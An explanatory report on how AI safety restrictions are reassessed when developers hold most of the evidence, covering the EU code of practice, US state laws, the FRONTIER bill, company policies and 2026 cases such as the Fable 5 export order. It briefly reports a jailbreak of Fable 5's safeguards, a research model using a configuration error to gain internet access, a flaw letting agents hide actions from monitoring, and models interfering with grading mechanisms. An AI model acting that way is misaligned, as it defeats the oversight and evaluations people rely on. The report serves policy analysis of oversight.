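# Periodic reassessment of AI safety measures when the evidence comes mainly from developers

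## Safety measures, review decisions and the developer's record

Periodic reassessment of AI safety measures means reviewing a restriction on an AI system some time after it took effect to decide whether it still fits the risk. The restriction, or safety measure, may be a filter on what users can ask, a short list of approved customers, a halt in training or a government order. The reviewer, who examines the evidence, may be a regulator, a government testing body, an outside evaluator or, often, the board of the company that built the system.

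Suppose a developer sells access to a model with expert knowledge of biology. For six months, a classifier, which is a smaller AI system, has screened users' requests and blocked those it judges dangerous. The developer now wants to make the classifier less strict. It reports that the classifier blocks thousands of harmless questions from nurses and students, that no misuse has come to light, and that a retrained version will still catch the dangerous requests. These claims may all be true, but the developer ran the tests, keeps the logs and wrote the summary, and the reviewer has little other evidence. She can check the file for contradictions, but she can't easily find out what the developer left out.

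Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a similar decision in August 2026. It had launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower classifier, which cut these handovers by about 85% in the company's own testing. That figure measures inconvenience to users. As for the risk, Anthropic wrote that it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful content, but the main text gives no rate of dangerous requests missed.

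### Measures and decisions

A classifier is a technical safeguard. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, by the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes three classes of safeguard. A classifier would count as a system safeguard, which keeps a person who already has access from getting harmful output. Access safeguards keep that person from getting access at all. Maintenance safeguards are meant to keep the other two effective over time.

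Limits on access can come from a company, a government or both. In June 2026 OpenAI temporarily restricted its model GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers, at the Trump administration's request, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). A legal order leaves the company less choice. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and its more powerful Mythos 5, and Anthropic said the order forced it to take both models down for everyone.

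A pause stops work on a system before its public release. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. A delayed release is a similar measure. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic would hold back its newest model, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Anthropic imposed this delay itself, and it will also gather the evidence and decide whether to extend it.

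At a reassessment, the reviewer can keep a measure, tighten it, loosen it or lift it. Actual decisions tend to combine these options. Two weeks after the Commerce Department's order, the administration loosened it by letting Anthropic supply some "trusted" US firms, according to Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Days later it lifted the order, but Mythos 5 remained available only to a select group of US organisations with federal approval. OpenAI lifted its pause on 1 October and at the same time barred internet access during training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic's August update let more everyday health questions through but kept the block on virology, toxicology and molecular design. A reviewer therefore needs evidence for each part of a proposal, because good results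 on questions about lab reports don't justify relaxing restrictions on virology.

### How reassessment differs from approval before release

Someone who approves a system before release relies on tests and forecasts because the public has not yet used it. By the time of a reassessment, which some laws schedule in advance, the safety measure has been in use and has produced evidence that no test before release could supply: requests that a classifier blocked, complaints from users, attacks that failed and perhaps some that succeeded.

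The developer's record was collected while the safety measure was in place, so nobody sees what would have happened if the model had answered a blocked request. Six months without an incident could mean that the classifier turned attackers away, that no competent attacker tried, that the model could never have helped one, or that somebody succeeded and nobody noticed. Loosening the classifier would be reckless if it had been turning attackers away, but harmless if the model could never have helped them. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, describe the same difficulty in hiring. An employer sees the job performance mainly of the people it hired, so it can learn little from its files about the applicants it rejected.

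The history also goes out of date. AISI recommends regular reassessment because a safeguard that was strong enough at release can weaken as people find new jailbreaks (ways of wording or structuring a request to get past the safeguard). The product changes too, and AISI lists events that call for fresh testing, including new tools such as web search, fine-tuning for special fields, longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and the release of third-party agent frameworks. A six-month history may therefore partly describe an earlier version of the product, which nobody can test if the developer has withdrawn it.

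### What the record contains

The record is all the evidence before the reviewer when the decision is made. It usually draws on six kinds of material.

| Evidence | Who can produce it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests: what the model can do | The developer, and outsiders with access to the model | Anyone who can run the same model; for a closed model, those whom the developer admits |
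| Safeguard tests: how hard the measure is to get round | The developer, hired attackers, independent researchers | Testers with access to the same version of the safeguard |
| Usage logs | Whoever stores them: developer, cloud host or customer | Very few outsiders without permission or a court order |
| Incident reports | The developer, users, victims, researchers | Investigators who can compare them with the logs |
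| Expert judgement | Specialists inside and outside the company | Other specialists who have the same data |
| Safety case | Normally the developer | Government bodies or accredited third parties, if they can reach the underlying evidence |

How well outsiders can test a model's capabilities depends largely on whether the model is open or closed. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, explains that anyone may download, run and inspect an open-weight model, while outsiders can reach a closed one only through interfaces that the developer controls. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of outside testing, goes further, stating that under current law independent verifiers have only behavioural access, which means they can send the model inputs and study its outputs. This access works well for checking claims that break down into testable pieces, such as a claim that the model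 refuses a given class of request, but poorly for checking a claim that the model has no hidden objectives.

Safeguard tests mentioned by AISI include red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the safeguard, runs on fixed sets of requests, and automated attacks. AISI wants third parties either to gather this evidence or to assess what the developer gathered. The second arrangement is much weaker, because an assessor who receives finished results depends on the developer's choice of attacks. Even outsiders who run their own tests may not see what the developer does about their findings. During a 2026 pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting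 its production safeguards. The Straits Times noted that the two evaluators had not verified the fixes.

Developers sometimes can't read the usage logs of their own models. In November 2026 Anthropic introduced a system that lets business customers keep their own prompts and responses for the required 30 days, under their own encryption keys. Business Standard's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that Anthropic's software periodically scans the stored data and alerts the company if something looks wrong, but does not give it access to the data. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* (2026) reports that Anthropic also acknowledged, in a filing with the US securities regulator, that its monitoring does not reach every deployment. Reviewers who request logs should first establish which logs exist and who holds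 them.

Outsiders can contribute to incident reports more easily than to any other part of the record. Anthropic says that security researchers at Amazon, its main cloud provider, prompted the June order by reporting that they had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Companies' own handling of incidents seems inconsistent. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on safeguards, cites research that even leading firms often lack a system for connecting incidents to their safety documents. A company without such a system could report an incident honestly but fail to revise the safety argument that the incident undermines.

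Expert judgement is not independent when the expert has a stake in what is being judged. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) study court disputes over TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a DNA sample came from a given person. In a 2015 California case, the court refused to let the defence see the source code, partly because expert testimony and published validation studies already existed. The program's developer, who had a financial interest in it, had generated much of that evidence. In 2021, a New Jersey court granted access after noting that he had written six of the seven studies. But courts declined to compel disclosure in 21 of the 24 proceedings that Cen and colleagues counted with a dispute over the code.

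*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. A safety case makes a main claim, for instance that a loosened classifier still stops an untrained person from getting help with a weapon. It then presents evidence, such as test results, and an argument linking that evidence to the claim. In a worked example from AISI, a hypothetical developer has a red team attack its safeguards, estimates from the results how much effort misuse would take, and uses that estimate in deciding whether to deploy the system.

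Lee and colleagues have the developer build the safety case and a government body or an accredited third party validate it, since the validator can look for gaps. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concerns Google DeepMind's argument that a model cannot scheme, meaning pursue its own aims while hiding them from its overseers. It describes a safety case as incomplete if known objections are unanswered and nobody has argued for accepting the remaining risk. It also calls for evidence that the controls were operating in the setting under discussion. This evidence matters a great deal at a reassessment, because an impressive test of a classifier proves little if part of the traffic never passed through it.

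### Why developers hold most of the evidence

Cen and colleagues list seven things that AI companies have and their opponents in court usually lack: the model, the data, internal documents, logs, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. A reviewer with no statutory power to demand them is in much the same position as those opponents. The developer can in principle hand over the first four, but the recipient needs the other three to make use of them.

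In the copyright suit by *The New York Times* against Microsoft and OpenAI, OpenAI provided two virtual machines on which the newspapers' lawyers could search its training data for the papers' articles. The *Times* spent over 150 hours on the work, and then the programs and search results on one machine disappeared. The *Times* blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed improper handling of the machines. Even with access, the plaintiffs depended on the company's equipment and its knowledge of its own data.

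Staff are as scarce as computing power. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as relying on companies to disclose the evidence behind their risk management, because they hold much of the relevant expertise, while giving government bodies powers to verify that evidence. According to the paper's credits, one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

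Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts protecting intellectual property and model security as legitimate grounds for saying little about training data, but notes that the lack of information makes outside assessment harder. User privacy is another ground. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that a detailed account of a safeguard may help people to break it. This is a strong reason not to publish such an account but a much weaker reason not to show it to a reviewer in confidence, and companies that cite the risk do not always distinguish between the two. Confidential access also has limits. When Anthropic gave METR access close to that of its own risk staff in October 2026, it withheld customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level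 access in AI safety push*.

The imbalance is worst for models that a company uses only internally, which outsiders may not even know to ask about. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, sort the information outsiders would need into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that regulators need facts such as training compute and capabilities to establish that a system falls under their authority, but can't compel a company to supply those facts until they have done so. Cen and colleagues found the same circular problem in the courts, where a claimant needs evidence to justify a request for evidence.

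### Four kinds of defective record

A record is false if it contains untrue statements, as it would if the red team in the opening example got past the classifier forty times and the developer's summary reported only four. This kind of error can occur without anyone at the company lying. According to IBTimes UK's summary, Anthropic's securities filing describes incidents in which models tried to interfere with the mechanisms that evaluate or grade them. If a model succeeded, an honest employee could pass on a test result that is too favourable.

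A record can omit something important even when every statement in it is true. The documentation for FST, another program for analysing DNA, described the method but did not reveal that the program ignored certain weakly informative stretches of DNA, a choice that later turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt. Checking each sentence of the documentation would not have revealed the problem. Only an audit of the source code did, and Cen and colleagues point out that the auditors had the code only because a court had ordered its disclosure.

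A one-sided record comes wholly or mostly from the party that the measure restricts. It may be true and complete, but the reviewer has no independent way to tell. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot said that it had removed cyber-related data from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit the model's hacking ability. On the company's internal benchmark the model scored 81%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the measure. Moonshot built the benchmark, ran both versions and announced the result, which nobody had independently verified, according to The Business Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by 4 November, which would let others test the model themselves, an opportunity that developers of closed models don't offer.

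A default record is incomplete because a party did not answer or did not take part. Suppose a regulator asks the developer of the biology classifier for every known case in which a user got past it, and the developer does not reply by the deadline. The regulator then has to decide using its own few tests, a letter from a university laboratory and some press reports. Such a record can easily be skewed against the developer, since it contains only what other people were able to find out.

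## What current rules require at a review

The rules that apply determine whether the developer of the biology classifier had to answer the regulator, and what the regulator can do about the lack of an answer. Rules for frontier AI (the most capable models) differ mainly in what triggers a review, who writes the record, who can demand more, what the reviewer can order, and what happens if the developer files nothing.

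### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risk. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, describes one way to meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the signatories, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI laboratories.

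A company that signs the Code keeps a Framework, which describes how it manages systemic risk in general, and Model Reports, in which it argues that the risks of particular models are acceptable. It must assess the Framework every 12 months, starting when it puts a model on the market. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework no longer suits the risks or that the company isn't following it. The Code's examples of such grounds include near misses and safeguards that have become materially less effective. In the assessment, the company must consider how it expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. It must also list its departures from the Framework since the last assessment, with reasons.

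Model Reports have a shorter cycle. If a model is among the developer's most capable on the market, the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, must get an updated report at least every six months. The developer can skip the update in any of three cases:

- The model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) and affordances (what its tools and surroundings let it do) have not changed since the last report.
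- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every risk the developer has identified.

The developer must also update the report, even if no scheduled update is due, when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. These grounds can include new tools, new uses, a serious incident or a better test method. The original report must describe the foreseeable conditions under which its argument would fail, and it needs updating if one of them occurs. This may be the most useful provision in the Code for a later reviewer, because the developer has to name those conditions before it has any reason to explain them away.

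Suppose the developer of the biology classifier has signed the Code and wants to switch to the looser version. If the change undermines the case in its Model Report, the developer has to repeat the full risk assessment and update the report before users get the new version. But the developer itself judges whether the change does that. If it concludes that the retrained classifier protects people just as well, it can switch without updating the Model Report, and the AI Office may learn of the change only from the next six-monthly report. The Office might not learn of it even then, because the Code doesn't define affordances and leaves unclear whether a looser filter counts as a change in them.

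The developer writes almost all of this record, though the Code limits how selective the developer can be. A Model Report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks. It must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have tried to draw out the model's full capabilities. The developer may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it. The developer must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can show what a test looked like, but they give very little information about how often a safeguard fails. If a classifier missed one dangerous request in ten, five random samples would contain no misses about 59% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it usually should at a reassessment.

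#### When a developer may do without outside evaluators

The Code normally requires qualified independent evaluators to test a model alongside the developer's own staff, with two exceptions. One applies if a developer started looking for evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint anyone suitable. The developer may then go ahead without them, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

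The other exception covers models that are similarly safe or safer. To use it, the developer compares the new model with a reference model and must be able to show that it foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about, that the new model scores no higher on lightweight capability benchmarks (apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk), and that no known difference in behaviour or safeguards would materially raise the risk. The developer makes this comparison itself but must justify it in the Model Report.

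The weak point is the choice of reference model. A model can qualify either because it has been through the Code's full assessment or because it was on the market before the Commission published the chapter. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Still, a developer could justify skipping independent testing of a new model by comparing it to a predecessor that no independent evaluator ever tested.

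After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the same exception applies. Evaluators could test the biology model with its classifier switched off to find out whether the model was ever able to help an attacker, a question that six months without an incident does not settle.

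#### What the Commission can demand and order

Under the Code, a developer that has signed it and finds a risk unacceptable must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again. The Commission has separate powers under the AI Act, which it has been able to use against these developers since August 2026. It can request documents and information under Article 91. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so under Article 92, with access that can extend to source code. Under Article 93, it can request safeguards, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

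A developer that intentionally or negligently ignores a request for information, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a Model Report is missing, the model stays on the market until the developer withdraws it or the Commission acts. The Code allows a report to arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report with the main justification.

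Companies that refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did, still have these duties. Kodama and Chen quote Commission guidelines under which such companies should explain how their own measures comply, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. According to the guidelines, non-signatories may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will understand less about what they do. This seems sensible, but it only works if the AI Office has the staff to make those requests.

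### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10^26 computing operations. Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company can therefore loosen a safeguard described in its framework and justify the change afterwards. If the framework never mentioned the safeguard, this provision doesn't require the company to explain the change at all.

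Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. The deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents are firmer, at 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

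Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to publish or transmit a required document can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same limit applies to false or misleading statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the company's own framework. For the smallest company that qualifies as a large developer, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Officials cannot use the law to suspend a model or order a developer to keep a particular safeguard.

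These limits follow from the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* explains that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. Annual frameworks and quarterly summaries are reasonable tools for that, but they are much less useful to a reviewer who has to decide this month whether a classifier can be loosened.

When a law makes a company's own framework enforceable, the company can limit what the state can fine it for by promising less. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, should reduce this problem somewhat because it requires more detailed frameworks than SB 53. It also allows 72 hours instead of 15 days for reporting incidents, but Kodama and Chen describe it as otherwise quite similar. Illinois's SB 315 goes further on verification by requiring yearly independent audits from 2028. Until then, the developer remains the main source of evidence under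 all three laws.

Two other California bills concern who may check AI developers' work, but neither specifies when a developer must reconsider a safeguard. The 2025 drafts of SB 813 proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify the safety of AI models, and that certified developers receive some protection from lawsuits. The 2025 version of AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them.

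### The White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI with President Trump. The accord is voluntary and largely concerns measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). An auditor under such an arrangement sees only what the company agrees to show. If a company stops cooperating, the government cannot impose a legal penalty under the accord.

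The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would create binding federal duties. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, and in September it was pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). At that point, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote was possible in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

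*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays Politico's reporting that Trahan is now reworking the bill and may advance it without her fellow sponsor, Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. One dispute is over state law. The July text would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, whereas Trahan's 19 November outline would let more protective state laws stand. She had not released the full revised text by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

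#### Regular reviews under the July text

The July version sorts developers by size. Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report with each new or substantially modified model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, would also need an independent audit each year to check whether it follows its own framework. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan gives the thresholds for a "very large" developer as $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. Such a company would have to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

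The verifier would have a broader job than the auditor, assessing whether the company's framework and safeguards are adequate as well as whether the company follows them. *The FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) requires a report at least every six months, which the verifier must send to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The report must describe any material limit on the verifier's access, so readers can at least see where the evidence is incomplete. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do about the recommendations, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether those actions are enough.

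Some reviews would start outside the six-month cycle. If new information shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the verifier must report this within seven days of reaching that conclusion. The Under Secretary could also demand a new assessment at any time, for example to reproduce a finding or to check that a developer made a promised correction. For the biology classifier, she could have an outside body repeat the developer's tests before relying on them. The European Code places no equivalent duty on outside evaluators to correct their earlier reports.

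The penalties for missing documents vary widely. A developer that breaks the reporting rules or denies its verifier access could face up to $1 million per violation per day. Large developers would also have to file a yearly disclosure statement identifying their owners and contacts, and the bill forbids them to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without one. The fine for breaking that ban is only $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is small for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction, which is probably the stronger threat.

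#### Emergency orders

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The Secretary could limit the order to particular users, uses or means of access, or make it depend on whether specified safeguards are in place. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require written findings and expire after 90 days, unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding.

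Each order must also describe the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the risk has passed. This lets both sides know what they need evidence about. It also means the restriction ends if the Secretary can't support a new finding. If the developer holds the relevant tests and logs, a restriction could therefore end even though the full evidence would have justified keeping it. The verifier's right of access reduces this danger for very large developers. Smaller developers need not retain a verifier, so for them nobody has the duty the bill gives verifiers to refer an imminent risk to the Secretary within 72 hours.

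### Company policies

Companies also write their own rules for review, which tend to deal more directly with the decisions staff have to make. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten as version 3.0 in February 2026, requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic writes the report and can redact the public copy. The policy requires outside review only in certain circumstances, and in those cases the reviewers see a version with few or no redactions.

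Version 3.0 also changed what happens after an unfavourable review. Under earlier versions, Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not put in place the safeguards that a model's capabilities required. Under the new policy, the decision to delay depends partly on whether Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic reasoned that a company pausing alone might leave the frontier to less careful developers. The new policy also adds a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals on which the company reports its progress.

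That is a fair worry, but the change makes the policy much harder to check. Under the old pledge, a reviewer could in principle check compliance using evidence about the model and its safeguards. Now the reviewer also needs to know how far Anthropic is ahead of its rivals. Those rivals hold much of the evidence, and Anthropic itself can only estimate it.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties review to a model's capabilities instead of a fixed schedule. When a model reaches the "High" level in an area such as biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, it also needs safeguards during development. Staff write reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, which an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews before making a recommendation. The company's leaders then decide, and a board committee oversees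 the process. The advisory group can seek outside tests, but the framework does not require them for every decision.

Unusually, that framework also has a rule for loosening safeguards. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The rule applies only when the loosening responds to a competitor. A developer that wants to loosen a classifier because it keeps blocking nurses would have to rely on the ordinary judgement that the remaining safeguards are sufficient.

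Neither policy sets a fine for a late or missing report. California can impose one under SB 53, but only if the company includes the reporting commitment in the framework it publishes under that law.

### Which rules decide whether a measure continues

Most of these rules require an updated document. A developer could meet every SB 53 deadline without anyone deciding whether the biology classifier should stay as strict as it is. The European Code comes closer to requiring this decision, since a full assessment ends with a decision on whether the model's risks are acceptable with its safeguards in place. But a developer can pass that assessment with a classifier that is far too strict, or one that does nothing because the model was never dangerous. The Code's recitals refer to proportionate measures, but no provision requires the developer to justify each safeguard separately. The verifiers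 in the FRONTIER bill would also judge safeguards as a whole.

Only the bill's emergency orders force a decision on a specific restriction, because the restriction expires unless the Secretary makes a new finding. These orders would apply to very few cases. No rule compared here sets a deadline for justifying the continued use of an ordinary classifier or access limit, or requires an independent reviewer to approve its removal.

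| Rules | What triggers a review | Who writes the record | Who can demand more | What the reviewer can order | If nothing is filed | What someone must decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code and AI Act | 12 months for the Framework; six months for leading models, with exceptions; material changes and incidents | Developer, with outside evaluators unless exempt | Commission | Safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Possible fine; model stays on the market unless someone acts | Whether the model's risks are acceptable |
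| California's SB 53 | Yearly framework review; quarterly summaries; new models; incidents | Developer | Attorney General, through enforcement | No suspension; courts can impose penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Whether the framework needs updating |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much as in California, with faster incident reports | Developer | State authorities | Mainly penalties | Penalties | Whether the framework needs updating |
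| Illinois's SB 315 | Yearly audit from 2028 | Developer and independent auditor | Auditor, within the audit | Auditor reports and does not regulate | Enforcement by the state | Whether the developer complies |
| White House accord | Voluntary audits | Company and its auditors | Nobody by force of the accord | Nothing binding | No legal penalty | Auditors' view of safety |
| FRONTIER bill: regular reviews | Yearly audit; verifier's report every six months for the largest developers; official demand | Developer, auditor and verifier | Auditor, verifier, Under Secretary and Attorney General | New assessments; courts can order compliance | Daily fines or an injunction | Whether the framework is followed and, for the largest, adequate |
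| FRONTIER bill: emergency orders | Imminent catastrophic risk; expiry after 45 or 90 days | Secretary of Commerce, partly from developers' evidence | Under Secretary, by ordering assessments of the largest developers | Suspension or restriction | Order lapses without a fresh finding | Whether this restriction should continue |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | Risk report every three to six months | Anthropic | Outside reviewers, in certain circumstances | Reviewers advise; Anthropic decides | No fine under the policy | Whether risks and safeguards justify going ahead |
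| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | A model reaches a capability threshold | OpenAI staff | Internal Safety Advisory Group | Group advises; leaders can withhold release | No fine under the framework | Whether safeguards are sufficient |

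## Three restrictions relaxed in 2026 and the evidence behind them

Companies and governments reconsider particular restrictions even when no rule requires them to. In the summer of 2026, the US Commerce Department lifted its export-control order on two Anthropic models, Anthropic loosened the biology classifier on one of them, and OpenAI restarted its largest training run after pausing it for weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI had placed their limits on themselves. In each case, most of what the public knows about the evidence comes from the developer.

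### The export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to the company said that Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government and received approval to release it, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

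The approval lasted less than a week. Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House. According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, former White House AI czar David Sacks said that the government then asked Amodei to fix the problem or take the model offline, and that Amodei refused.

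On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop supplying both models to foreign nationals without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Lutnick relied on a 2018 export-control law that the department had never used in this way. Export-control experts doubted that the law applied, because customers reach these models remotely and the regulations don't control remote access.

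Lutnick's stated reason for the order was that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but the argument that followed was mostly about the jailbreak. These risks are connected, since a foreign agency would gain more from a model whose safeguards fail, but evidence about one isn't enough to assess the other. Even a perfect classifier would not tell the department who was using the model, and an American criminal could still use a jailbreak if nationality checks were perfect. Someone reviewing the order against Lutnick's stated reason would have needed evidence about foreign access, and Anthropic published almost none.

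#### The tests of weaker models

Anthropic's main evidence against the order was a comparison with less capable models. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including the lightweight Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of an exploit.

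This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but much weaker evidence about the technique that produced them. A test that every model passes can't show which model is more dangerous, and Fable 5 might have done far more against harder targets once someone got past its safeguards. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no abilities unique to its most powerful models, but to establish that, testers would have to try it on tasks that the weaker models fail.

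The administration, by contrast, said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. If so, Anthropic's comparison didn't address the administration's concern. Amazon could have helped settle the matter, but its spokesperson said only that the company doesn't share details of such discussions with governments.

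One outside expert, Luta Security founder Katie Moussouris, did assess Amazon's paper. She concluded that the researchers had not bypassed a guardrail and that the model had done ordinary defensive work. She argued that removing that ability would make the model worse at legitimate security tasks. Anthropic had asked her for the assessment, as The Record reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's frontier cybersecurity AI models*. That doesn't make her wrong, but it means Anthropic chose the expert.

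#### The new classifier and CAISI's verdict

While disputing that the bypass was dangerous, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block it. The company reported that the classifier stopped the technique in over 99% of cases. (CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as 99.9%, but Anthropic claimed only "over 99%".)

The figure covers one known technique. It does not measure how well the classifier handles a different jailbreak, or an attacker who studies the new classifier and adapts. Even for the known technique, if the classifier stopped exactly 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic responds that the answers that get through would not be detailed enough to help an attacker. This may well be right, but the blocking rate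 does not show it, and Anthropic published no test results for it.

Anthropic also reported that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is probably the most valuable evidence in the record, because CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the order and has no model to sell. But the public account of its verdict comes from Anthropic and omits the number of attacks, the methods and the failures.

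According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and praised both. If the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, CAISI's tests don't explain why the department blocked Fable 5 on 12 June, or what had changed by 30 June.

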